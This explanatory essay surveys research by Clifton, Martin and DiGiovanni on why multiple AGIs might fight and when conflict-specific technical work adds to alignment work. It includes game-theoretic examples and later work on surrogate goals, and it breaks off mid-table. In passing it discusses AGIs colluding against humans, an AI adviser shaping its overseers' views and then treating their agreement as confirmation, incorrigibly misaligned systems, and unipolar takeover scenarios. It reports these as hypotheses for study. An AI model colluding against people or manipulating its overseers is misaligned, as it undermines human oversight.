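# Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni on when technical work can prevent AGI conflict

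## When would work aimed at AGI conflict add anything to alignment work?

*When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (2022), by Jesse Clifton, Sammy Martin and Anthony DiGiovanni, is a series of three posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI systems safe. It concerns the danger that several artificial general intelligence (AGI) systems, meaning AI systems about as capable as people or more so across most tasks, will fight one another and do great harm. All three were researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a group that works on s-risks, its term for outcomes with suffering on an astronomical scale. Clifton stepped down as CLR's executive director in January 2025, but conflict between powerful AI systems remains the main subject of its research, according to CLR's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025). The posts condense a longer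 draft, and Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni warn in the introductory post that the short version consists mostly of definitions and concepts, with few concrete examples.

Several research agendas had addressed the risk of AGI conflict by 2022. One was CLR's own, published under the name of the Effective Altruism Foundation. Another was by Critch and Krueger (2020), who asked in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* how technical AI research could better serve humanity's long-term survival. Prioritizing such an agenda assumes that AGI conflict could destroy a great deal of value and that studying conflict in particular is a good way to prevent it. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni accept the first assumption and examine whether the second is true. Most AI safety research has the more general aim of getting an AI to do what the people in charge of it want. If that research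 succeeds, it might also prevent conflict between AIs, in which case research on conflict would add nothing.

### Several AGIs, each with an overseer

People disagree about how capable a system must be to count as an AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the threshold at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores AI systems on the kinds of tests that psychologists use on people. The argument about conflict depends little on the exact threshold, as long as more than one system can bargain, threaten and do serious damage.

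A multipolar takeoff is a period of rapid AI progress in which several AGIs or groups hold comparable power. In a unipolar outcome, one system becomes dominant. In *The Polarity Problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model which of the two to expect. In their simplest model, the first AGI wins if it can prepare an attack before a rival that started later catches up and prepares a defence. If the attack takes 30 days to prepare, the rival is 15 days behind and its defence takes 3 days, the rival is safe on day 18 and both survive. They tentatively lean towards expecting the first AGI to attack in time. They would still prefer a world with many AGIs. If each AGI has a one in ten chance of sharing humanity's values, a single winner has only that chance of being on humanity's side, whereas about a tenth of a large population would be. They make an exception for persistent war, in which humanity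 could become a "civilian casualty". So even on their view, the appeal of a multipolar world depends on how often its AGIs fight.

Each AGI in the posts acts for an overseer, who may be a person or a group. The AGI is intent-aligned if it tries to do what the overseer wants, even if it fails. Suppose an overseer sends an AGI to negotiate over a shipping lane, and the AGI walks out because it has misjudged how much she minds a delay. The AGI has made a bad mistake, but it is still intent-aligned because it was trying to do what she wanted. Much of the case for separate work on conflict depends on how much harm an intent-aligned AGI could still do.

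### Outcomes that nobody wanted

In the second post, *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton treats AGIs as maximisers of expected utility. Such an agent gives each possible consequence of an act a utility (a number for how good it is) and a probability, multiplies the two, adds up the products, and picks the act with the highest total. This is the prevailing theory of how to choose the means to one's ends, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022).

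Suppose two AGIs contest resources worth 100 to each of them. If they fight, each has an even chance of taking everything, and each loses 20 from the fighting. Fighting is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30 to each, while an even split is worth 50. Clifton would call a war between them costly conflict, because there is another outcome that every agent involved prefers to the one they got. Economists call the outcome of such a war inefficient. Clifton applies the test ex post, after the result is known. The winner of this war finishes with 80 and the loser with −20, so a division of 90 to 10 would have left both better off.

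It is not obvious how clever agents could end up there. The standard demonstration that they can is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the version that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor holds two bank robbers in separate cells and invites each to confess. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison with early parole, and if both keep silent, both get token sentences. With 3 for a robber's best result and 0 for the worst, the payoffs (first robber, then second) are these:

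| | Second keeps silent | Second confesses |
|---|---|---|
| First keeps silent | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| First confesses | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the second robber does, the first does better by confessing (3 instead of 2, or 1 instead of 0), and the same is true for the second. So both confess and get 1 each, though they would have got 2 each if both had stayed silent. Mutual confession is the game's only Nash equilibrium, an outcome from which no player can gain by changing only their own move. Extra intelligence would not help the robbers, but a binding contract would. Whether AGIs would fight depends partly on whether they could write the equivalent of such a contract.

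### The four claims

According to Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni of the Center on Long-Term Risk, work specific to conflict makes a difference only if two conditions hold, and each can hold in two ways.

The first condition is that AGIs won't always avoid conflict by themselves. They might fight because no settlement exists that all of them prefer to fighting, a claim the posts label "Conflict isn't Costly". Or they might fight even though such a settlement exists, because an AGI can become able to wage a ruinous war before it becomes able to prevent one. The posts label this claim "Capabilities aren't Sufficient". A reader who rejects both claims expects AGIs to settle their disputes unaided. Allan Dafoe, a researcher on AI governance and cooperation, named a closely related view the super-cooperative AGI hypothesis, which holds that sufficiently advanced AIs will be extremely good at cooperating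 with each other.

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni use "conflict" to mean conflict that is costly "by our lights", such as a war that destroys resources people would have used for things they value. Such a war will usually be costly by the AGIs' lights too, since they would have had uses for the same resources, but not necessarily. If one AGI in the example above wanted only to make its rival as badly off as possible, whatever pleased one would displease the other, so there would be no settlement that both preferred to war. The 40 units that the war destroys would still be lost to everyone else. Clifton considers conflict that is literally costless to an agent quite unlikely, and treats it as the extreme end of a range that includes milder spite.

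The second condition concerns alignment. Even if wars between AGIs were a serious danger, research on conflict would be redundant if intent alignment prevented every war that overseers would not want and nobody could make a misaligned AGI less likely to fight. For the research to add anything, at least one of two claims must therefore be true. Either intent-aligned AGIs, with the abilities they would probably have, can still get into wars that their overseers would not endorse ("Intent Alignment isn't Sufficient"), or developers can make an AGI less likely to fight even after failing to align it ("Intent Alignment isn't Necessary"). Losing control might already be an unrecoverable catastrophe, but Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni argue that wars between uncontrolled AGIs would still matter because conflict could bring about outcomes worse than extinction.

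The labels are all negations, and the authors themselves slip on them. The second post calls "Conflict isn't Costly" false at a point where the argument needs it to be true, and the caption to the diagram of the argument has AGIs able to avoid costly conflict where it should have them unable. With the claims turned into plain questions, the possible answers sort out like this:

| Would AGIs always avoid conflict unaided? | Would intent alignment prevent all unendorsed conflict? | Can developers make a misaligned AGI less likely to fight? | Room for conflict-specific work |
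|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Any answer | Any answer | None, as there is nothing to prevent |
| No | Yes | No | None, as alignment work does all that can be done |
| No | No | No | Only on AGIs that are aligned |
| No | Yes | Yes | Only as insurance against failed alignment |
| No | No | Yes | On both |

The columns are not fully independent. If aligned AGIs can stumble into a war that no overseer would endorse, then AGIs do not always avoid conflict, and the answer to the first question is already no. The first question lets sceptics who find the super-cooperative hypothesis convincing stop there, without forming any view about alignment.

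These conditions are necessary for the work to be worthwhile, but not sufficient. All of them could hold and the research could still be too hard, come too late, or prevent less harm per year of effort than alignment research would have. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni concede this in a note on scope. They expect few people to deny that conflict research could possibly help, and think the real disagreements are over how likely and how large the various conflicts are, how far one can intervene on an AI without aligning it, and how well particular interventions work compared with alignment.

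Two readers could give the same answer to every question in the table and still differ by a factor of 500 in their estimates of what the work is worth. To use invented numbers, one might put the chance of a catastrophic unendorsed war between aligned AGIs at 5 percent and think that research could remove a tenth of it, a gain of half a percentage point. The other might put the chance at 0.1 percent and think that research could remove a hundredth of it, a gain of 0.001 percentage points. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni defend mapping possibilities first by arguing that alignment research developed the same way. Early work such as Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had to argue that misaligned AI was possible at all, and the detailed reasons to expect it came later.

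### Which wars count

The comparison with alignment is also why the posts deal only with unendorsed conflict, which results from a sequence of decisions that no overseer would have approved, on reflection, at the time of deployment. If an AGI gradually persuades an overseer to approve a war that she would have rejected on reflection beforehand, the war still counts as unendorsed. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni admit that "on reflection" is vague, and they try to keep to cases where nobody could seriously doubt whether the conflict is endorsed.

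They make this restriction because some wars result purely from human motives. If overseers order their AGIs to start a plainly unjustified war, the fault lies with the overseers. Neither alignment research nor the kind of conflict research that the posts consider would solve this problem, and a well-aligned AGI might even carry out the order more effectively. Such wars are therefore no reason to choose one kind of research over the other.

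That sets aside a large part of the problem, on some views the largest. *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* argues that people's intentions conflict, that AIs aligned with different people will take over those conflicts, and that they will act on them too fast for any human procedure to intervene. It proposes resolving conflicts democratically, in a way that everyone affected endorses. The posts do cover some of these conflicts. If two governments want the same territory but neither would endorse the war that their AGIs start over it, the war still counts as unendorsed. But the definition requires that *no* overseer would have approved. If one government does want the war, the posts offer little, even about the other government's AGI, which may have preferred not to fight.

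### What the work would consist of

"Technical work" here means changes to the AI systems themselves, and the Center on Long-Term Risk authors sort it into three classes.

Some of this work would make AGIs better at cooperating. Examples are tools that let AGIs inspect one another to reduce their uncertainty, bargaining protocols, and conditional commitments, which are binding promises whose content depends on what the other side promises. This work belongs to the field of Cooperative AI, which takes agents' preferences as given and helps them get more of what they want by cooperating, rather than trying to make them kinder. However, the same tools might let self-interested overseers prove to each other that they are building kinder AIs.

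Other work would help AGIs understand what people want when cooperation is at stake. People make known mistakes when they bargain, such as the fixed-pie error, the assumption that whatever one side gains the other must lose. An AI that learns its overseer's preferences by watching her negotiate could mistake this error for one of her preferences. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni suggest learning methods that correct for it.

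The remaining class of work changes what the AGIs want, for instance by choosing training environments that don't reward spite. Inspection tools and protocols help AGIs that would settle if they could trust each other, but if an agent prefers fighting to every settlement on offer, only changing its preferences would work.

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni do not cover governance, so they do not weigh technical work against treaties or regulation. They assume, without arguing for it, that the expected losses from catastrophic wars between AGIs are high enough to make the question worth asking. A reader who thinks such wars far-fetched will give the whole argument less weight.

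Collusion is a more awkward omission, which the paper mentions only in a footnote. AGIs that can inspect each other and make binding promises can use the same abilities to combine against people. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's preference for many AGIs rests partly on the hope that people would keep some influence as members of a coalition, but AGIs that bargain very well might have little need of human partners. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni leave the analysis of this danger to others, while accepting that any overall judgement of the work has to consider it alongside the benefit of fewer wars between AGIs.

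## Why would capable AGIs fight when both would prefer a settlement?

Clifton bases his explanation of costly conflict on a theory of human wars. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argued that the central puzzle about war is that two governments fight although both would be better off with a settlement. He complained that most of the usual explanations don't address this puzzle. For instance, the lack of a world government explains why nobody stops a state from attacking, but not why the two sides fail to reach a deal they would both prefer.

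Fearon's illustration has the same numbers as the earlier example, in which two AGIs, A and B, can fight over 100 units at even odds and a cost of 20 each. War is worth 30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives A between 30 and 70. In general, if A would win with probability *p*, and war would cost the two sides *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> as shares of the prize, both prefer every split that gives A more than *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and less than *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. If A's chance of winning rises to 80 percent, the range shifts to between 60 and 100 but stays the same width. Superior strength therefore gets A a better deal but doesn't by itself explain a war. For war to happen, something must stop the two from reaching a deal in that range or from keeping it.

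### Hidden strength

Suppose A thinks there is a 70 percent chance that B is weak, in which case A would win a war four times out of five. If B is strong, the two are evenly matched. A makes one offer, which B can accept or refuse. A weak B expects to get nothing from war (0.2 × 100 − 20 = 0), so it will accept even an offer of nothing. A strong B expects to get 30 (0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30), so it will fight unless A offers at least that much.

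| A's offer to B | If B is weak (70%) | If B is strong (30%) | A's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | A keeps 70 | A keeps 70 | 70 |
| Nothing | A keeps 100 | War, worth 30 to A | 79 |

Offering nothing has the higher expected payoff for A, so A accepts a 30 percent chance of war. It would do the same whenever it thought the chance of weakness was above four in seven.

A strong B could announce its strength, but a weak B would make the same announcement, because it would gain 30 units if A believed it. A therefore has no reason to believe the announcement. Fearon argues that ignorance alone doesn't explain a war, since the two sides could talk. They must also have a motive to mislead each other. Clifton calls this combination of ignorance and motive an informational problem.

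### Promises that won't hold

Now suppose that neither side hides anything, but B is growing. A's chance of winning will fall from 50 percent to 20 percent next year, and B can reopen any deal they make today. War is worth 30 to A now. Next year it will be worth nothing to A and 60 to B, and the splits that beat war will give A between 0 and 40. If B concedes as little as it can then, A gets almost nothing, and if they settle on the midpoint, A gets 20. Either way, A does better to attack now. B would promise to give A 40 next year to prevent this, but once B is strong it would have no reason to keep the promise. Clifton calls this a commitment inability problem. It would disappear if B could bind itself to give A that share, or to stop growing.

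A would still wait if it expected to bargain very well, since it could get up to 40. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large a shift in power must be for the weakening side to attack even when it expects the best possible settlement. The growing side's gain in what it can secure by fighting must exceed what a war would destroy. Here B's gain is 30 and a war destroys 40, so the shift is too small. If A's chance were going to fall below 10 percent, B could secure more than 70 by fighting, and A would attack now however well it expected to bargain. Such shifts usually take years between states, but they might take much less time in a fast AI takeoff.

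Better information doesn't help with this kind of war. Powell points out that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, by which time the two sides normally know each other's strength well. Britain was very unsure of Hitler's aims in the 1930s and became more willing to fight as it grew more certain of them.

### Demands that clash

Clifton adds miscoordination, which is missing from Fearon's list. Suppose A and B must each lock in a demand of either 60 or 40 without knowing what the other will choose. Two demands of 40 lead to an even split, and two demands of 60 lead to war. The payoffs (A, then B) are these:

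| | B demands 40 | B demands 60 |
|---|---|---|
| A demands 40 | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| A demands 60 | 60, 40 | 30, 30 |

If A thinks B will demand 60 with probability *q*, A expects 60 − 30*q* from demanding 60 and 50 − 10*q* from demanding 40. The higher demand is better whenever *q* is below one half. If each side thinks the other has a 30 percent chance of demanding 60, each expects 51 from demanding 60 and 47 from demanding 40, so both demand 60 and they fight. This happens even though neither has lied and both can make promises, because each can also make a demand it can't take back.

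### The super-cooperative AGI hypothesis

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes, Bachrach and colleagues, 2020) reports that prominent scholars think cooperation between rational agents fails only because of informational or commitment problems. If that is true and advanced AIs can solve both kinds of problem, these AIs should hardly ever fight. This is the strongest argument for the super-cooperative AGI hypothesis.

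AGIs would have some ways of reaching a settlement that governments lack. Clifton suggests that they could make copies of themselves and let the other side inspect the copies. To make a treaty binding, they could jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry it out.

If B is able to prove its strength, that can be enough for A to learn how strong B is. A strong B proves its strength and gets a settlement instead of a war. A then infers that a B that offers no proof is weak. If there are many levels of strength, the strongest disclose first. The next strongest then gain nothing by staying silent, so they disclose too, and so on down the scale. Economists call this unravelling.

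Proving one's strength may not prevent war if the proof also reveals a weakness. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) give the example of a country, B, with a weak point in one of two places. With invented figures, suppose its rival A would gain 10 and B would lose 15 if A made a sneak attack on the right place, while A would lose 12 if it attacked the wrong one. At even odds A would lose 1 on average, so it doesn't attack. But inspectors who come to assess B's army will also find the weak point. If B is strong and lets them in, it gets a settlement worth 30 but then loses 15 to the sneak attack, leaving it with 15. War is worth 30 to B, so it would rather keep the inspectors out and fight.

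Both difficulties can be solved in theory. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each robber could submit a program that stays silent if the other program is identical and confesses otherwise. If both submit it, neither gains by switching. Kalai and colleagues generalised this in 2010 as the commitment folk theorem. If agents have no private information, can make conditional commitments and can act on a shared random signal, any achievable outcome that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself alone can be an equilibrium.

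DiGiovanni and Clifton extend the result to hidden information. Each side commits to reveal its secrets and accept the settlement if the other side commits to do the same. Otherwise, it punishes the other side and reveals nothing. B can now prove its strength because A has committed not to exploit the weak point, and an efficient peaceful equilibrium always exists.

A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself would fight an opponent whose code differed by a single character. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore adapt a more tolerant design by Caspar Oesterheld, whose program cooperates outright with some small probability and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies what it does. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until one of the simulated programs cooperates outright and every program above it copies that choice. An opponent can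 exploit this design slightly. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's version, if the probability of cooperating outright is 1 percent, an opponent can gain at most about 2 percent of the game's highest payoff by cheating.

These theorems require that the parties cannot fake a disclosure, trust the same random signal, and start with the same beliefs about how likely each kind of opponent is. DiGiovanni and Clifton call this an idealised standard, which neither human institutions nor the AI systems of the time could meet. Developers who don't coordinate might also build commitment devices that can't read one another.

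A could defeat inspection by offering a peaceful copy of itself while another program commands its weapons. DiGiovanni and Clifton accept that proving which code governs an agent's behaviour is an obstacle. They propose a sealed box in which copies read each other's code. The box deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out anything the other side has refused to disclose. This protects secrets but doesn't prove that the copies are genuine. A jointly built successor would be harder to fake because both sides would watch its construction, though each would still have to check that the other had handed over all its forces.

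### What could get in the way

Clifton gives three reasons why AGIs might fight despite these possibilities. The first is that redesigning oneself to be transparent may take a lot of time and resources, and an AGI that spends a year on it while its rival arms will end up like A in the example of the growing rival. The second is that early AGIs could be capable of starting a ruinous war well before they can inspect a rival's workings or design a trustworthy successor. Until then, they might be little better than people at solving these problems. Clifton expects both difficulties mainly in the early stages of a multipolar takeoff.

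The remaining reason is more speculative, but it would apply even to mature AGIs. How willing a vast AI civilisation is to fight may depend on so many things that the only way to find out is to run simulations of it that take a lot of compute, and it may be hard to verify that the civilisation has disclosed the truth. The first two reasons require only a period of months or years when destruction is easier than verification. Such a period seems likely enough to cast doubt on the super-cooperative hypothesis as a claim about early AGIs, though the two reasons cast much less doubt on it as a claim about the long run.

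Better commitment doesn't always make peace more likely. If A and B each demand 60, they will only haggle for longer if they can't lock in their demands, but they will go to war if they can. Credible threats are a further danger. Suppose B threatens to destroy 50 of A's units, losing 10 of its own in the process, unless A hands over 30. If everyone knows that B wouldn't go through with it, B has no reason to make the threat. But if there is a 70 percent chance that B has bound itself to carry it out, A loses 35 on average by refusing, so most opponents would hand over the 30. Even if one in five refuses on principle, B gains 22.6 on average by making the threat, and 14 percent of its threats end in destruction.

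Clifton reports, without giving details, that some of CLR's internal models show this pattern. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) says that Kovařík and colleagues reached a similar result in 2023 about agents that can give up some of their payoff to simulate each other. Simulation helps when distrust is the only obstacle to cooperation, but it can leave agents worse off by making new threats possible. A research programme that simply made AGIs better at making commitments could therefore do harm.

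### Is the list complete?

Clifton believes that hidden information, inability to commit and miscoordination account for all costly conflict between agents that maximise expected utility, apart from a few implausible edge cases. An appendix gives an informal argument. If nothing is hidden, the commitment folk theorem guarantees a peaceful equilibrium to agents that can make conditional commitments and randomise together. So if every equilibrium involves fighting, the agents must lack one of those abilities or have private information that they can't or won't disclose. If a peaceful equilibrium exists, they can still end up fighting because they settle into a worse one or misjudge each other's strategies.

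Clifton considers it unlikely that agents would settle into a worse equilibrium, but the game with demands of 60 and 40 gives some reason for doubt. In the only equilibrium that treats A and B alike, each demands 60 half the time, and a quarter of their disputes end in war. Two AGIs that reason identically and have no agreed way to break the tie might well end up there. The other edge case, in which an agent refuses to cooperate because it fears an opponent that punishes only cooperators, is far-fetched.

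Goods that can't be divided cause more trouble. Suppose the 100 units are a holy site that only one side can hold. Clifton's main text treats war over such a site as a commitment failure, a footnote denies that the war is inefficient, and the appendix puts it in a separate category. Powell's analysis supports the main text. A coin toss is worth 50 to each side and war only 30, so both prefer the toss. But the loser of the toss has nothing and could still fight for 30, so the deal holds only if both can bind themselves to the result. According to Fearon, Mafia families seem to have avoided wars by allotting construction contracts by lottery. The footnote's claim also conflicts with Clifton's own test for costly conflict, because war leaves the winner with 80 and the loser with −20, while surrender without a fight would have left them with 100 and 0.

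Clifton's argument also does not cover agents who disagree about the odds of winning. In Fearon's example, if each side is certain of victory, each values war at 80, so no split of 100 can satisfy both. Fearon attributes such disagreements to hidden information because he thinks fully rational agents with the same evidence would reach the same estimate. Clifton assumes only that each agent maximises expected utility according to its own beliefs, so two AGIs built on different assumptions could both expect to win even after sharing all their evidence.

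The case for adding miscoordination as a cause is stronger, though political scientists have been wary of it. Fearon suggested coordination failure to Powell as another cause of war, but Powell thought it a weak explanation without a theory of why players would end up in a bad equilibrium when a good one exists.

### Why able negotiators might still clash

In *Taboo "equilibrium"*, DiGiovanni (2026) has since tried to explain how such failures come about, starting from two AGIs that hide nothing and can make fully credible conditional commitments. B could look at A's commitment first and then demand whatever is left, but A can anticipate this and commit to demanding more from anyone who looks. In the game above, looking would then get B 40. If B thinks A will demand 60 only 30 percent of the time when B doesn't look, B expects 51 on average from demanding 60 without looking. Each AGI may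 therefore prefer not to look at the other's commitment.

B could instead commit to a program that lowers its demand whenever the two demands clash, but A can commit to demanding more from that sort of program too. The remaining hope is that two AGIs that reason alike will each treat their own choice as evidence of what the other will choose. DiGiovanni replies that even AGIs with the same theory of rational choice may model the dispute differently or notice different evidence.

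This limits what the folk theorems can show. They prove that a peaceful equilibrium exists, but A and B have many, with splits ranging from 31–69 to 69–31. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) observe in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* that earlier work on agents that read each other's code concentrated on such equilibria and neglected the failure to reach one. Conditional commitments solve the Prisoner's Dilemma because both robbers agree on which outcome to aim for. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni is more worried about bargaining, where the parties disagree about which outcome to aim for.

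DiGiovanni argues that advanced AIs may not learn to predict each other from experience, because past dealings may have been at lower stakes and the other side will have changed its beliefs since. On this view, nothing guarantees that their demands will be compatible, though clashes are neither inevitable nor necessarily rational. DiGiovanni doesn't estimate how often clashes would happen, and the argument rests on reasoning about hypothetical agents rather than experiments. It still shows that solving the informational and commitment problems wouldn't by itself guarantee peace.

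DiGiovanni's companion post, *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), describes the period before each side knows which program the other has chosen. During this period, an AGI can make partial commitments, improve its abilities, or open and close the channels through which it learns of the other's commitments. Suppose A is preparing a sophisticated program but can't yet commit to it. A might close its channel so that B gains nothing by rushing to lock in a high demand, though B might do the same. For simplicity, DiGiovanni leaves out hidden information, reputation and the choices of human developers.

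The harm from incompatible demands depends on what each side has committed to do when they clash. A commenter on the post proposed penalties that grow with the size of the overreach. Under that rule, if both sides insisted on 51 percent, each would end up with 47 percent, a far smaller loss than a war. CLR's favoured remedy, the safe Pareto improvement, is also a fallback for clashing demands, designed to leave no party worse off than before.

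## Why might AGIs that do what their overseers want still fight?

An AGI that tries to do what its overseer wants won't start a war out of its own spite or ambition, but it could still get into one by mistake. In their third post, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni explain this with a distinction from the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. On Hubinger's account, people can rely on an AI to do nothing they would consider bad if it is both intent-aligned and "capability robust", meaning that it performs well by its own standards once deployed. If intent-aligned AGIs fight a war that none of their overseers would endorse, capability robustness must have been missing.

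AGIs that do what their overseers want go to war only if two things go wrong. First, an AGI lacks some ability needed for cooperation, or misunderstands what its overseer wants from the dispute. Second, consulting the overseer fails to prevent the war.

An AGI's blunders and its failures to reach its overseer may have a common cause, which would make them more likely to happen together. Suppose an AGI blunders in 5 percent of its disputes and can't reach its overseer in 10 percent. If the two failures are unrelated, both happen and the dispute goes wrong in half a percent of cases. If the AGI blunders only in sudden crises, when it also can't reach its overseer, 5 percent of disputes go wrong.

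### What an aligned AGI might lack or misread

Wanting to serve an overseer doesn't give an AGI the ability to prove its strength, bind itself to a deal, or avoid making demands that clash with another agent's. These are the abilities that prevent costly conflict in general.

An AGI could also be wrong about how bad its overseer thinks a particular war would be. In the running example, A puts its cost of fighting at 20, so it values war at 30. Suppose the true cost to A's overseer is 45. If B offers 25 units, A refuses and fights, even though its overseer values war at only 5.

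Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni separate this kind of preference from "meta-preferences", which concern how the overseer would want to think through a hard bargaining problem. For instance, she might have views on whether to look at the other side's commitments before making her own. Consulting her about meta-preferences probably helps less, because most people could say roughly how much they would hate a war, but few have a considered view on the order in which to make commitments.

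General reasoning ability may not supply these skills automatically. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) reports simulations in which leading language models haggled over a sale, made repeated offers on how to divide a sum, and traded resources. The models didn't converge on one best strategy, and opening offers strongly predicted the final deals. They also tended to propose the same generic prices even when their own valuations differed. Even a loyal negotiator would serve its overseer badly if it did this. But these were low-stakes games with 2025 models, so they are weak evidence about AGIs.

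### When asking the overseer would not help

An intent-aligned AGI should check its understanding with its overseer before it does anything irreversible, and this would expose many mistakes. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni describe six situations in which checking would not be enough.

Sometimes the AGI can't consult its overseers. They may be absent, perhaps because an opening attack has killed them or cut them off, or there may be no time to ask. For example, the AGI can't wait for a cabinet to meet if a rival's cyberattack will disable it in ninety seconds.

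In other cases the AGI could ask its overseer but would gain nothing from it. It may be so confident about what she wants that it sees no need to check. Or it may check, but her values have become corrupted since deployment, so her approval is no longer evidence of what she would have wanted on reflection.

The last two situations result from earlier choices. An overseer may hand a decision to an AGI in order to commit herself. For example, a government that wants its threat of retaliation to be believed might give up the power to call it off. If the AGI consulted her at the last moment, that would defeat the purpose. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* also treats delegation as a way to commit, and DiGiovanni lists handing later decisions to a successor among the commitments an AI could make. Finally, developers may have locked in a poor design, in which case the overseer's advice can't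 give the AGI an ability it was built without.

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni describe a case in which a poor design leads to a conflict that the overseer approves. Suppose A's developers build it without any way to make conditional commitments, and it then faces B in a Prisoner's Dilemma. B would cooperate with any agent that had committed to do the same, but A can't commit, so B defects. A asks its overseer what to do, and she approves defecting because it is the best move left given A's design. Both sides get a payoff of 1 when they could have had 2. On reflection, though, the overseer would not have endorsed building A that way.

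In another case, the AGI advises a group and overestimates how hawkish its members are. For example, a cabinet would settle for 40 of the 100 units, but its adviser believes it would insist on 60. The adviser drafts options and summaries on that assumption. The ministers read that their position is 60, come to believe it, and confirm it when the adviser asks. Consulting them makes things worse, because the adviser treats an opinion it created as evidence that it was right.

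### Does this stretch the word "unendorsed"?

In both cases, the overseers approve the decision that starts the conflict. The conflicts count as unendorsed only because the definition also covers the earlier decisions that led to that one.

With a definition this broad, intent alignment is almost trivially not enough to prevent conflict, since good intentions don't protect an AI from every engineering mistake its developers make. But the definition suits the question of the posts, which is whether research on conflict could add anything to research on alignment. Such research could help, for example, a developer who would otherwise leave out conditional commitments because nobody had explained their importance.

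The adviser is a harder case because, to call its war unendorsed, we would have to know what the ministers would have thought without the adviser, and they might have become more hawkish anyway. Many people would also regard an AI that reshapes its overseers' values as an alignment problem, even if it does so accidentally. If they are right, ordinary alignment research may already cover it, and the case is weaker evidence that separate work is needed.

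### Could aligned AGIs do the research later?

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni think some of this research is worth doing now, even though intent-aligned AGIs could probably do it much faster than people can. An AGI might lock in a bad commitment, or distort its overseers' thinking about bargaining, before anyone asks it to study the subject. Preventing such early mistakes is part of the first line of research they recommend.

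They also point out that AI systems might become incorrigibly misaligned before they can contribute much. This is a reason to work on conflict between misaligned AGIs, but it doesn't answer the objection about aligned ones.

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni concede that aligned assistants may be able to do much of the work. They therefore say researchers should give low priority to questions that can wait and high priority to working out how to use the assistants.

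CLR has since begun to plan for this. In April 2026 it published DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*. Safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) are changes to how agents bargain that leave none of them worse off, however they would otherwise have bargained. DiGiovanni's informal impression was that the models of the time mostly reasoned poorly about SPIs, even with plenty of background material, though they helped with some conceptual tasks. DiGiovanni thought the range of tasks they could help with might soon grow quickly.

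CLR is building a benchmark to find out which parts of the research it can delegate. The tasks include repairing faulty theoretical claims, reproducing unpublished results, and distinguishing important objections from merely plausible ones. DiGiovanni expects checking to be a bottleneck because conceptual arguments are often hard to verify quickly. An assistant that produces persuasive but subtly wrong arguments about commitments could do harm even if it was trying to help.

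### Moving threats onto something harmless

The 2022 posts propose a manual for overseers on training aligned AGIs to avoid these failures. It might include advice to prevent some kinds of reasoning altogether, such as reasoning about distant superintelligences. Most of CLR's later work on careful bargaining focuses more narrowly on making failed negotiations less destructive without changing what either side demands.

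One way to do this is to give the AI a surrogate goal, an extra goal that draws threats away from what the overseer really values. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob tells his AI agent to treat Alice burning $100 as equally bad as the adverts. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and she burns the money, Bob loses nothing.

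Alice has no reason to switch to the harmless threat if both threats work equally well and cost her the same. In DiGiovanni's version, the agent cares slightly more about the surrogate goal. It might give in to a threat to burn $99 as readily as to a threat to spend $100 on adverts, so Alice saves a dollar by choosing the harmless threat. She also has to believe that the agent has the surrogate goal.

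Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could behave as Bob's agent should. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money, and measured whether a model responded to both in the same way. Two methods worked much better than instructing the model to adopt the goal. The first fine-tuned the model on its own responses to ordinary threats. The second had the model detect a surrogate threat, translate it into the corresponding ordinary threat, and respond to the translation in a fresh context. The final prompt doesn't mention surrogate goals, so the model can't dismiss the threat as harmless.

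Fine-tuning and the three-step method matched the two responses about equally well, and the three-step method had the fewest side effects in other situations. The fine-tuning used GPT-3.5, which was already an old model. These tests show that developers can build the target's half of the arrangement, but the scheme works only if a threatener also trusts it and switches.

### Changing the game without agreeing on what is fair

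Surrogate goals are one kind of SPI. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) describes another for the game of Chicken, in which A and B each choose to dare or swerve. In this version, B can also concede outright, which gives A a payoff of 8 and B a payoff of 0. B would never do this by default, because swerving always gives it a higher payoff.

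Before they play, A and B agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on slips of paper and to carry out a fixed plan for each combination. If only A writes "dare", B concedes and A pays it 3. If both write "dare", a weighted lottery makes them crash 5 times in 12 and swerve otherwise. The payoffs (A, then B) change as follows:

| | Original game | Game with slips |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
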